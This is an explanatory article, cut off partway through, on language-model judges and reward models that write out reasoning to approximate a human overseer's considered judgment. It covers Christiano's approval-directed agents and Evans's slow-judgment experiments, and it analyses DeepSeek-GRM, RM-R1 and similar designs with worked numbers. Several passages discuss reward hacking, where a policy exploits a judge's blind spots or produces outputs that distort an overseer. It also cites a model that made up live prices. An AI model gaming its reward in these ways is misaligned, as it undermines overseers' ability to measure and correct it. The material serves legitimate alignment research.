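# Language models that simulate an overseer's extended deliberation as a reward signal

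## What it means to simulate an overseer's slow judgment

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers train it first to continue passages from a large body of human writing, then to give answers that suit its users. In much of this later training, the model writes an answer, some procedure scores it in place of those users, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the score the "reward", the model being trained the "policy", and the method "reinforcement learning". The overseer is the person or group whose judgment the score should reflect.

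Training can require millions of scores, far more than people can supply, so developers build a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. In the classic method, people see two answers, y1 and y2, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r(x, y) such that the probability of a person preferring y1 is 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The developers then train the policy to raise the average score of its answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

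That recipe doesn't require the reward model to go through any of the thinking a person would do. Since 2024, however, developers have increasingly trained policies on scores from language models that write out long reasoning first. One interpretation is that these models simulate a human overseer's slow thinking, whereas older reward models only predicted its result. Most of the concepts needed to assess this interpretation come from work done before language models could reason at length.

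### Quick verdicts and considered verdicts

Slow judgment matters only if thinking longer changes people's verdicts, and often it doesn't. People can tell within seconds that a lecture with no audible sound is bad, and more thought won't change their minds. But a lecture can also look useful at first and turn out to be full of errors once somebody traces its sources. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to distinguish fast judgments, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may take research, calculation and discussion. Clicks and "likes" mostly record fast judgments, but a student choosing what to study from would rather have slow ones.

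The same team, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, tried to measure the gap. More than 800 people gave 25,000 probability judgments on two kinds of question: estimation puzzles (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) and the truth of statements by US politicians. On the puzzles, each person answered within 15 seconds, then could revise the answer during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. On the political statements, the periods were longer and people could search the web. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. The team considered the dataset a poor testing ground, partly because extra work on the tasks improved answers too little.

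*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by Evans, reported an earlier pilot that found a clearer difference. The average of the quickest judgments was right on 59% of the puzzles, and the average of the slowest was right on 79%. On the political statements, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%. Extra time also made people more confident, and on the political statements their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to grow. A few more minutes of thinking usually moves people's judgments in the right direction, but does not reliably make them good. These experiments also stopped at nine minutes, well short of the hours or days in the theoretical proposals.

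### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their operators intend, made the best-known of those proposals in *Approval directed agents* (2014). It describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best serves its own objective.

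Hugh never has to rate anything because the rating is hypothetical, so he can be slow. He can spend longer on a decision than it is worth, examine billions of small steps one at a time, or use powerful computers and a staff of assistants. However, Hugh's judgment still limits how well Arthur can perform. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think good after long study, which may not be the best moves.

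Christiano also sketched how a programmer might implement the rule using a system that could assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate how good action a was on a scale from 0 to 1. The program repeats the question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The programmer can specify a wiser overseer by rewriting the question. This was a thought experiment in 2014, but a developer can now type nearly the same question into a language model.

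The rating scale also needs care, as another of Christiano's examples shows. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, Arthur drives across, because doing so has an expected rating of 0.99. Christiano proposes that Hugh reward only what was sensible given the information Arthur had, and rate a fatal mistake far below excessive caution. A modern judge that scores answers only as right or wrong has the same defect wherever some errors do much more harm than others.

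### Collecting, predicting and simulating

h_T(x, y) denotes the overseer's verdict on answer y to prompt x after time T. (Evans used similar notation, where h(x; t) is a person's guess after time t and h*(x) is the judgment after long deliberation, for example five days.) Christiano's rule is to choose the y with the highest expected h_T(x, y), where T is a few hours. A developer can obtain that quantity in three ways.

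One way to obtain the overseer's slow judgment is to have the overseer spend the time T and write down the verdict. This gives h_T itself, but it is too expensive to do at scale. If finding the errors in one lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, as Evans and colleagues pointed out, nobody will collect millions of such labels. Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* proposes to reduce the labour by having a program consult the person on a random 1% of questions and add the answers to a log. On the other 99%, the program outputs a powerful predictor's estimate, based on the log, of what the person would have answered.

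That 99% comes from prediction, which goes straight from the case (x, y) to an expected verdict and skips the thinking in between. Evans and colleagues also used prediction, training simple algorithms on many fast judgments and a few slow ones. One of their most accurate methods was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored both the question's wording and who had answered, so it had no information about the question's subject. It worked to the extent that it did because early answers help predict later ones.

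The remaining option is to simulate the overseer's deliberation. A language model reads x and y and writes a chain of thought z, intermediate reasoning that stands in for the overseer's own, and the developer takes the verdict v(z) from the end of it. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, a second chain may reach a different verdict, so developers often average v(z) over several chains. Evans and colleagues mentioned this option in 2018, as an attempt to emulate human deliberation directly, but left it to others. The language models they tried could not learn even the simpler prediction task from the small amount of data available.

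Predicting and simulating differ in degree. A reader commenting on Christiano's post *Recent AI safety work* supposed that an approval-directed agent must contain a near-perfect simulation of a person, and asked how it would differ from an upload, a human mind copied into software. The reply, very probably by Christiano (another commenter in the thread thanks "Paul"), was that such an agent no more needs to simulate a person than a goal-directed agent needs to simulate the universe. Both make predictions, one about approval and the other about consequences, and those predictions can be good or bad. The approval-directed agent comes to resemble an emulation only in the limit of unbounded computing power.

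The instruction "estimate what Hugh would say" doesn't specify a method of estimation, so a judge can fall anywhere between prediction and simulation. A network that outputs only a number still performs a great deal of internal computation, some of which may amount to checking a date, and a chain of thought can add nothing to a verdict that was settled before the first word. A judge is closer to simulation the more v(z) depends on z, which can be tested by changing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes. It is also closer the more the steps in z are ones the overseer would take, or would at least accept on seeing them. For example, a judge that writes "Answer B is more accurate" and then a score has only made a prediction. A judge that looks up a figure, finds that it contradicts the answer and lowers the score it had been about to give is much nearer to simulation.

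### One pair of answers

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A is five paragraphs long. It explains air pressure clearly, gives the boiling point as 85 °C, and adds a table of cooking times based on that figure. Answer B takes two sentences to give the boiling point as about 70 °C and explain that this is because the air pressure there is roughly a third of its value at sea level.

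A reader with thirty seconds sees that A is fuller and better organised than B, and scores A 0.8 and B 0.6. With an hour, the same reader looks up the pressure at the summit, checks the boiling point in a table, and discovers that water boils at 85 °C at about half that altitude. The cooking times are also wrong because they are based on the same mistake. The reader now scores A 0.3 and B 0.9. Thus h_T(x, A) exceeds h_T(x, B) when T is thirty seconds, and the order reverses when T is an hour. A policy trained on the quick scores learns to write more answers like A.

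Three judges might all prefer B for different reasons. The first, a predictor trained on one-hour verdicts, has learned that shorter answers tended to win in its training data. The second writes a chain of thought that cites padding in A and never mentions the temperature. The third calculates the boiling point from the pressure and finds the error. All three agree with the careful reader on this pair, so measuring agreement can't distinguish them. If answer A were cut to a single sentence that still gives 85 °C, the first two judges would lose their reasons for preferring B, but the error would still be a reason for the third to prefer it.

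### Five senses of tracking the human

The claim that a judge "tracks" its overseer can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the plainest sense, a judge simulates an overseer's slow judgment if it gives the same verdicts, so that on new cases v(z) matches h_T(x, y) or puts pairs of answers in the same order. Outcome-only training, which rewards a judge solely when its final verdict matches a stored label, aims at this. Matching the overseer is a different target from matching the truth, even on factual questions. Evans and colleagues included a "clairvoyant" predictor that had the correct answer to every question and forecast that each person would give it with full confidence. Its mean squared error in predicting people's slow judgments was 0.242 on the political statements and 0.216 on the puzzles, compared with 0.137 and 0.138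 for always guessing 50%. Much of that error is the penalty for overconfidence. But a milder version, which for each true or false question forecast the probability that people typically gave, scored 0.111 on the puzzles, still worse than the 0.098 from the pooled regression on human answers.

A judge could also share the overseer's reasons, which in the Everest case means lowering A's score because of the temperature. The reason has to affect the score, so a chain of thought that mentions the temperature is not enough if the score would have been the same without the mention.

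Where the overseer is a group, h_T(x, y) is a spread of verdicts, and a judge might reproduce that spread. Suppose half the members would give an answer 0 and the other half 1. A judge that always outputs 0.5 matches the average but doesn't show that the group is split. Sampling many chains of thought does produce a spread, but variation in a model's wording may not match any disagreement among people. Differences among people are also hard to measure. Evans and colleagues had a median of five questions per person, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds of their participants were equally accurate and that the measured differences between them were noise.

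People also change their minds while deliberating. Evans illustrated this with an imagined judge, Alice, who assesses Mitt Romney's claim to have cut the size of the Massachusetts government. Alice puts the probability that the claim is true at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine, and 0% in the end. In the pilot study, participants judging political statements crossed the 50% line in 12% of cases in the second period, 11% in the third, and 5% in the fourth. A judge that tracked people in this sense would reverse itself in the same cases as they do, and in response to the same kinds of discovery. Two judges with identical final scores can differ in when and why they reverse, and the difference shows when new evidence arrives.

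Last, and most important for training, the score might stay sound when a policy is trained on it, so h_T should rise as the policy changes to raise v(z). Agreement on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee this, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that the judge overrates by mistake. Evans argued that optimising easily obtained signals may improve the slow judgment for a while, but that the two eventually diverge. Reward hacking is the usual name for a policy gaining a high score without the quality that the score should measure. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes an extreme case of the underlying problem, in which a predictor is right on 99.999% of random questions but may still be useless, since nearly all random questions are gibberish and it could fail on every question that anyone would really ask.

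The hope behind simulated deliberation is that a judge that shares the overseer's reasons will give sound scores. If the judge lowers A's score because of the temperature, the policy cannot recover the points by writing less or formatting better, and has to get the temperature right. This argument is plausible but needs testing, because shared reasons may be neither sufficient nor necessary for sound scores. A judge might reason as people do and share their blind spots, which the policy will then find. Or it might check answers by methods no person would use and be harder to fool as a result. Even a perfect simulation of the overseer could be misled. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* warns that a system trained on human approval may produce proposals so optimised that reading them distorts the reader's judgment, and a simulation of that reader would be distorted in the same way.

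### How long, and with what help

These comparisons are meaningless until someone specifies what the overseer's reflection consists of. Philosophers faced this problem earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises John Rawls's account of moral reasoning, in which a judgment counts as "considered" when a person makes it in circumstances appropriate for moral deliberation. This definition therefore depends on which circumstances are appropriate.

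Too little time to reflect defeats the purpose. Christiano observes in *Implementing our considered judgment* that a four-year-old's reflections on political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, and that an adult with only a few seconds would not do much better. The essay allows a few days, along with programming, experiments, conversation and an oracle that instantly returns the person's own considered judgment on any other question. This definition is deliberately circular. If J is the oracle and R(J) is the answers the person reaches with access to J, then J counts as the person's considered judgment when R(J) = J, so that further reflection changes nothing. At least one such J exists if answers may be random, but it need not be a good one. Christiano's example of a bad one is an answer that works like a virus, leading whoever reads it to give the same answer to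 every question.

*Approval directed agents* raises the worry that thinking for a very long time, or discovering that he is inside a thought experiment, might change Hugh's priorities. He might care less about the real world, or decide that it was a simulation. The Hugh of today might then reject the verdict he reaches. Christiano therefore suggests asking for only a few hours of thought, which is easier to predict and close enough to ordinary life that Hugh's values and beliefs should not change much. The request can also specify that he spends those hours at a desk "under completely normal conditions", to make such changes even less likely.

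In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that a few hours might be enough to oversee a capable system, because the overseer judges actions rather than whole futures. Suppose that an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer has to work out which box is the better bet given the AI's evidence, and think about it for at least as long as the AI did, but does not have to find out where the diamond is. The overseer therefore needs to know what the AI knows, but does not need the wisdom to evaluate the next billion years, which nobody has. Knowing what the AI knows is still demanding when the AI has read far more than the overseer, and Christiano expected people to need help from other AI systems. The essay leaves open whether a practical amount of reflection, such as a week of work with AI assistants, can leave a person well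 enough informed.

The definition of an overseer's slow judgment should therefore specify what help the overseer has, as well as how many hours. An overseer with a search engine will catch an error about the boiling point of water on Everest that an overseer working from memory might miss. A judge model that recalls the boiling point from its training data reaches the same verdict as the overseer with the search engine, but without looking anything up.

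The length of a model's chain of thought does not measure T. If developers train a judge to match labels that people gave after thirty seconds, it learns to reproduce those thirty-second verdicts, however long it reasons first. To know which verdict a judge is approximating, readers need to know how long its labelers took and what information they had, and datasets seldom record either. Evans and colleagues had this problem when they looked for existing collections of slow judgments. They considered reviews of academic papers, but the reviewers had not disclosed whether they spent ten minutes or two hours.

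## Reward models that write out a judgment before scoring

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different output layer. In place of the layer that chooses the next word, developers attach a small "reward head", which turns the network's internal state after it has read prompt x and answer y into a single number, r(x, y). They train it on labelled pairs, where y+ is the preferred answer and y− the other, to reduce the average of

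−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

Here σ is the formula that the previous section used for the probability that a person prefers one answer. Researchers call it the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If y+ scores 2 points higher than y−, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If y+ scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model most on pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

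A reward model that scores a response without writing anything first is a predictor in the previous section's sense. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul et al., 2024) points out that such a model has to do all its reasoning implicitly, in a single pass through the network. If it needs to work out the boiling point of water on Everest, for example, it can't write down the air pressure first. In 2024, three research teams let reward models write before scoring.

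### Three designs from 2024

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) deals mostly with school mathematics. Its judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a step-by-step check, and then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. The training problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks. The team showed Gemini a correct solution to compare against while it wrote the checks. Without one, keeping every check that ended in the right "Yes" or "No" would have kept many poor ones, since a guess is right half the time. The judge trained on these checks was a smaller model and never saw the correct solution.

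One example shows what the written check can add. A customer pays $10 a month for Netflix and gets Hulu and Disney Plus, normally $10 each, at 20% off. The proposed solution treats $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, so it charges $8 for the bundle instead of $16. A scalar verifier gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative judge recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mismatch and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

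Choosing among Gemini's solutions with the new judge raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. But the 73% is for a single unchecked solution, and a scalar verifier would have captured much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues gave all three figures for a set of abstract algebra questions: one unchecked solution was right 37.9% of the time, the scalar verifier's choice 50%, and the generative judge's choice 53.5%. On elementary mathematics, the judge led the scalar verifier by only half a percentage point. Writing out a judgment helped more on harder problems, even though the judge had trained only on easy ones.

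Ankner and colleagues kept the reward head but had the model write a critique first, so that the head reads the prompt, the answer and the critique together. They took prompts from two public collections, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, and had a small Llama model from Meta write two answers to each. A far larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, picked the better answer and wrote critiques of both. The team trained the judge to imitate those critiques, then trained the reward head on critiques the judge wrote itself. Training the head on the larger model's critiques instead lowered accuracy by 5.60 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters and by 3.03 points for one with 70 billion. When trained on their own critiques, the two judges beat scalar models of the same size by 4.65 and 5.84 points on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse answer each. The benefit was smaller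 when the judges picked the best of 16 answers to realistic user requests, where win rates rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge with no reward head. The judge reads two answers side by side, writes its reasoning, and ends with a token that names the winner. The final verdict is the majority of 32 runs. The team trained on UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs and, separately, on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The judge generated its own reasoning, and training made it favour chains of thought that ended in the labelled verdict over those that did not. On new UltraFeedback pairs it was right 73.9% of the time, no better than a scalar model. It did better than the scalar model on unfamiliar material. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the scalar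 model did worse than chance.

The way the reasoning is produced matters a good deal. Mahan and colleagues also showed a model the correct verdict and asked it to write reasons for it. A judge trained on those reasons did just as well on familiar data, but on RewardBench it did worse than the same model did before this training. The team suspects that the reasons were too unlike what the judge would write unaided. Another possibility is that a model shown the verdict only has to justify it, whereas Gemini, given a correct solution, still had to find the error.

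Mahan's team found almost no gain over the untrained model from training it only to imitate reasoning chains that reached the correct verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing. STaR, a method of this kind, raised the judge's agreement with a stronger judge model from 60.0% to 60.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%.

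### Whose verdicts these judges learned

None of the three teams trained on the verdicts of people who had deliberated at length. Zhang and colleagues used an answer key as the ground truth. Ankner and colleagues used the judgments of Llama-3.1-405B, which also judged the comparisons where win rates rose. Mahan and colleagues describe their aim as matching human preferences, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model. Their results show that writing out a judgment before scoring helps a model reproduce stored labels, particularly on new kinds of question, but not how any of these models compares with a person's considered verdict.

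Ankner and colleagues wrote that critiques from people would have been ideal, and used the large model's critiques to approximate them. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques that people wrote. The workshop abstract of *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* also claims that a scalar model typically learns an average over many people, while a judge that writes critiques can reason about several preferences. This claim can't be tested with training labels from a single model.

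### DeepSeek's judge that writes its own criteria

A judge scoring a mathematical answer has something definite to check, but for a request such as "help me revise for my exam", somebody first has to decide what a good answer would be. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, had the judge make that decision. They built their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, on Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

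The judge reads a prompt and one or more answers. It then writes criteria for that particular case, called principles, with percentage weights, analyses each answer against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Its instructions give it four general criteria to start from: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. When a student asked for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies, the judge gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to being engaging. It scored the two answers 8 and 9, ranking them in the same order as the label. A scalar model that DeepSeek had trained for comparison scored the other answer higher.

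A preliminary experiment had suggested that criteria help only if they are the right ones. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without written criteria, 75.9% with criteria it wrote itself, and 77.8% with a filtered set. The untrained Gemma model scored 59.1% without criteria, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with the filtered set. The gains from the filtered criteria probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because the team kept only criteria that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict, apparently on the same questions.

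Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. It begins with rejective fine-tuning, which teaches the format. An existing DeepSeek model judges each training case three times, and the team discards every judgment that fails to rank the labelled best answer first. They also discard cases where all three judgments are right, as too easy. Because the model gets some cases wrong every time, they try again with the correct verdict in the prompt. They noticed that with this hint the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks, which fits Mahan's experience with reasons written after the fact. The team then trains the new judge to imitate the 186,000 remaining examples, mixed with about a million ordinary instruction examples.

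The judge is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes four judgments of the same case, each with its own criteria. A judgment gets a reward of +1 if it gives the labelled best answer strictly the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The GRPO algorithm compares each judgment's reward with the group average and makes the better judgments more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the format intact. When the penalty was too low, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question and became biased on others.

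This is outcome-only training, in which nobody grades the criteria or the critique. A judgment with irrelevant criteria that reaches the correct verdict by luck earns the same +1 as a careful one. The criteria do improve accuracy, which fell from 69.9% to 67.5% across four benchmark sets when the team removed them. But the training rewards the judge for choosing the criteria an overseer would choose only insofar as they lead to the labelled verdict more often.

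### Eight judgments, one reward

A judge that samples its words can judge the same case many times. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the order of the answers before each run, writes new criteria each time, and adds up the scores. With k runs, the reward for answer i is

S*(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k).

Eight scores between 1 and 10 add up to a total between 8 and 80, so the sum can separate answers that tie in a single run. A second model, which the team calls a meta reward model, can remove poor judgments before the scores are added. This scalar model reads the case and one written judgment and estimates whether the judgment is correct. By default, only the half of the judgments it rates highest count toward the total.

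Suppose the judge assesses the two Everest answers from the previous section, A (long but wrong) and B (short but correct). The numbers below are invented.

| Judgment | What the critique stresses | Score for A | Score for B | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completeness | 8 | 6 | −1.9 |
| 2 | Checks the temperature | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Clarity | 7 | 7 | −0.6 |
| 4 | Checks the temperature | 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
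| 5 | Level of detail | 8 | 7 | −1.2 |
| 6 | Doubts the cooking times | 5 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 7 | Helpful table | 9 | 6 | −2.4 |
| 8 | Checks the temperature | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |

The simple vote gives A a total of 48 and B a total of 60, or averages of 6.0 and 7.5. Three of the eight judgments favour A, the wrong answer, and one is a tie, but B still scores higher because the score gaps are larger in the judgments where the error was found. Keeping only the four judgments with the highest meta scores (2, 4, 6 and 8) gives totals of 16 and 34, or averages of 4.0 and 8.5. A policy in training would receive these averages as its reward, so filtering would discourage answers like A much more strongly.

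A real case from Liu and colleagues follows the same pattern. Two short programs were meant to compute a number sequence, but one added an extra term. In its first attempt, the judge wrote that both programs had a mistake and scored each 8. In its next two attempts, it found the actual error and scored the faulty program 5 and 7 and the sound one 9 and 10. Over the three attempts, the faulty program totaled 20 and the sound one 27. The meta reward model scored the first attempt −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7, so it would have correctly discarded the first.

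### More samples or a larger model

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and on two parts of a benchmark called PPE, one with crowdsourced preferences and one with answers that can be checked for correctness. The average accuracy across the four was as follows.

| Judgments sampled | Simple vote | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|
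| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the gain from voting comes from the first eight samples, and the next 24 add 0.4 points. Part of the gain only offsets the randomness that sampling introduces. A single judgment scores 69.9% when the judge always picks its most probable next word, and a vote of 32 improves on that by 1.1 points, or by 2.9 with filtering.

Other designs gained less from repetition. A judge that only named a winner went from 67.0% to 67.6% with eight votes. DeepSeek's reimplementation of the critique-then-reward-head design went from 68.5% to 68.8%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its score hardly varying even when the critique changed a lot. Such a judge may be closer to a scalar predictor that also writes text than to a simulation of deliberation. Ankner and colleagues had found that averaging 16 critiques helped only on reasoning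 questions, by at most 0.70 points, and that accuracy on problems with more than two steps began to fall after eight critiques.

To compare sampling with model size, DeepSeek trained larger judges and tested them on RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0% with a single judgment, 88.5% when voting over 32 judgments, and 89.8% with eight judgments and filtering. A 671-billion-parameter judge scored 88.4% with a single judgment. Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling more judgments can work better than training a larger model. However, DeepSeek trained the judges above 27 billion parameters without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 of the selected judgments. With the full training, a larger judge might well have scored higher than the smaller one did with sampling.

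The labels behind these percentages may also be wrong. In a case that Liu and colleagues list as a failure, a user had asked for promising cryptocurrencies and complained that the "real time" prices were wrong. One answer admitted to having no live data and explained where to look. The other apologised and supplied a new table of prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first answer, 7 to 5, but the second was labelled as better, so the benchmark counted this as an error. Unless the model that wrote the table could look up prices, it made them up, and an overseer with an hour to check them would probably prefer the first answer too. DeepSeek-GRM may still have reached that verdict for the wrong reasons, because its critique also missed the problem and praised the second answer for accurate prices.

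### What an average of short deliberations simulates

An overseer who thinks for an hour can use what she learns early on to decide what to do next. Averaging eight sampled judgments doesn't reproduce this, because each is generated without access to the others. If most people who read the Everest answers for thirty seconds prefer A, polling a thousand of them won't reveal what a reader would conclude after checking a table of boiling points.

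A simple model shows how much averaging can do. Write a judgment's score as h + b + e, where h is the overseer's considered verdict, b is an error common to all the judge's samples on this case, and e is noise that differs independently from sample to sample, with variance s². The expected squared error of an average over k samples is

b² + s²/k.

With b = 1.5 and s = 2 on the ten-point scale, the error is 6.25 for one sample, 2.75 for eight and 2.38 for 32. It never falls below 2.25, no matter how many samples the developer takes. Majority voting has a similar limit, and it can also make accuracy worse. If each judgment is right with probability 60%, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right with probability 40%, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

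DeepSeek's figures suggest how large the error shared across samples can be. On the PPE questions with checkable answers, the judge was right 59.5% of the time with one sample and 60.4% with 32. With the correct answer for reference, it was right 91.6% of the time. On the programming questions in that set, it scored at chance, with 50.1% for a single judgment and 49.9% for a vote of 32. The judge could apply a fact well when given it, but lacked that fact in nearly every sample. An overseer with a search engine or a computer to run the programs would often find it in a few minutes.

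Some shared errors can be corrected. Judges often favour an answer because of its position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this bias along with a model's preference for its own output. Shuffling the answers between runs turns position bias into noise, which averages out. Shuffling does not reduce self-preference or change the instructions, which award points for level of detail in every run, so the wrong Everest answer still gains points for being detailed.

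Liu and colleagues interpret voting more favourably. They suggest that if each set of criteria represents one perspective, many sets may reflect the real distribution of perspectives more accurately. The vote would then simulate a panel rather than a single reader who forgets things. This is possible, but all the sets come from one network trained on one set of labels, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the range of criteria with the range that real people would use. The judgments are also generated separately, so an error noted in one has no effect on the others.

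Unlike averaging, filtering lets one good judgment outweigh many bad ones. On the checkable PPE questions, a vote of all 32 judgments scored 60.4%, the best 16 scored 63.2%, the best eight 64.7%, and the single judgment that the meta reward model rated highest 65.2%. On RMB, a single judgment scored 65.2%, below the 70.3% from a vote of 16. This difference makes sense if judging factual questions depends on spotting an error, while judging helpfulness and harm benefits from several views. But the meta reward model also reads the answers themselves, and DeepSeek's ordinary scalar model scored 66.7% on the same PPE questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from quickly predicting which answer is right rather than from recognizing better reasoning.

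The other way to use more computation is to write one long chain of thought in which later steps build on earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 95.6% on the reasoning questions in a 300-item sample of RewardBench, well above the 86.9% that DeepSeek-GRM reached with 32 votes on the full set. But it scored only 84.9% on the sample as a whole, and it wrote far more text than DeepSeek-GRM. Judges trained specifically for such long reasoning soon followed.

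### Use in production training

Accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that anyone trains a released model this way. But DeepSeek used its general model, DeepSeek-V3, as a judge some months before Self-Principled Critique Tuning and DeepSeek-GRM. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model judged answers to open-ended questions, with voting, and that these judgments served as feedback for its own alignment training. Six votes raised its RewardBench accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

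In 2025, Liu and colleagues still listed using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning as future work. They wrote that generative judges are much less efficient than scalar ones, which hinders large-scale use, although eight samples generated in parallel take little longer than one. Benchmark accuracy also does not show whether a judge's scores are suitable for GRPO, because a benchmark only checks whether the better answer scores higher, whereas GRPO uses the size of the scores. *R3* (2025), a study of reward models that write explanations, obtained generally stronger and steadier results from a method that learns from pairs of answers than from GRPO. It attributes the difference to poorly calibrated generative scores, in which a two-point gap does not reliably reflect the same difference in quality.

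DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, describes training separate expert models, partly with GRPO, and then merging them into one. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and that the generative model still needed evaluation data guided by rubrics (written lists of grading criteria). Kili's report is second-hand evidence that generative reward models are used in production. The judge it describes relies on criteria prepared in advance, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria for every case.

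## Judges trained by reinforcement learning to think longer

DeepSeek-GRM uses extra computation to write many short judgments of the same case. In May 2025, three research teams instead trained judges to write one long chain of thought, using reinforcement learning, a method developers were already using to teach models mathematics.

The method needs a final answer that a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with a key and rewards a match, however the model got there. No key exists for questions such as which of two replies to a worried parent is kinder, but a preference dataset records which reply somebody chose, and a program can check whether a judge's verdict matches that record. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *J1* to train a single judge on both mathematics problems and ordinary user requests.

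### The objective and GRPO

Each training case consists of a prompt x, two answers, and a stored label l that names the better answer. The judge writes its reasoning and ends with a verdict v. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, set the reward R at +1 if v = l and −1 otherwise, and trained the judge to maximise

E[R] − β · KL(judge, starting model).

E[R] is the average reward. The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β = 0.001. If the judge matches the label with probability p, its average reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so apart from the small penalty, training maximises the rate of agreement with the labels. This is outcome-only training, as with DeepSeek-GRM.

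GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, turns this objective into changes to the network. The judge makes several attempts at the same case, seven in RM-R1. A program gives each attempt i its reward r(i), and the algorithm then calculates the attempt's "advantage", which says how far its reward lies above or below the average for the group:

A(i) = (r(i) − group average) / group standard deviation.

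Training makes every word more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Once a word's probability has moved by about 20%, moving it further in that step doesn't improve the training objective, so a single batch of cases can't change the judge too much.

Suppose a judge makes seven attempts at comparing the two Everest answers, and B is correctly labelled as the better one. The judge chooses B in five attempts and A in two. The average reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each attempt ending in B has an advantage of 0.63 and each ending in A has −1.58. All five attempts ending in B get 0.63, even if the judge calculated the temperature in three of them and only objected to padding in the other two. If all seven attempts end in the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing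 from the case.

### RM-R1

Chen's team, most of them at the University of Illinois, built RM-R1 on Alibaba's Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judge first classifies each case as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning case, it solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat case, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, explains the weights, and quotes or summarises the answers as it applies the rubric. DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own criteria, but solving the problem first is new, and a careful human marker without an answer key would do the same.

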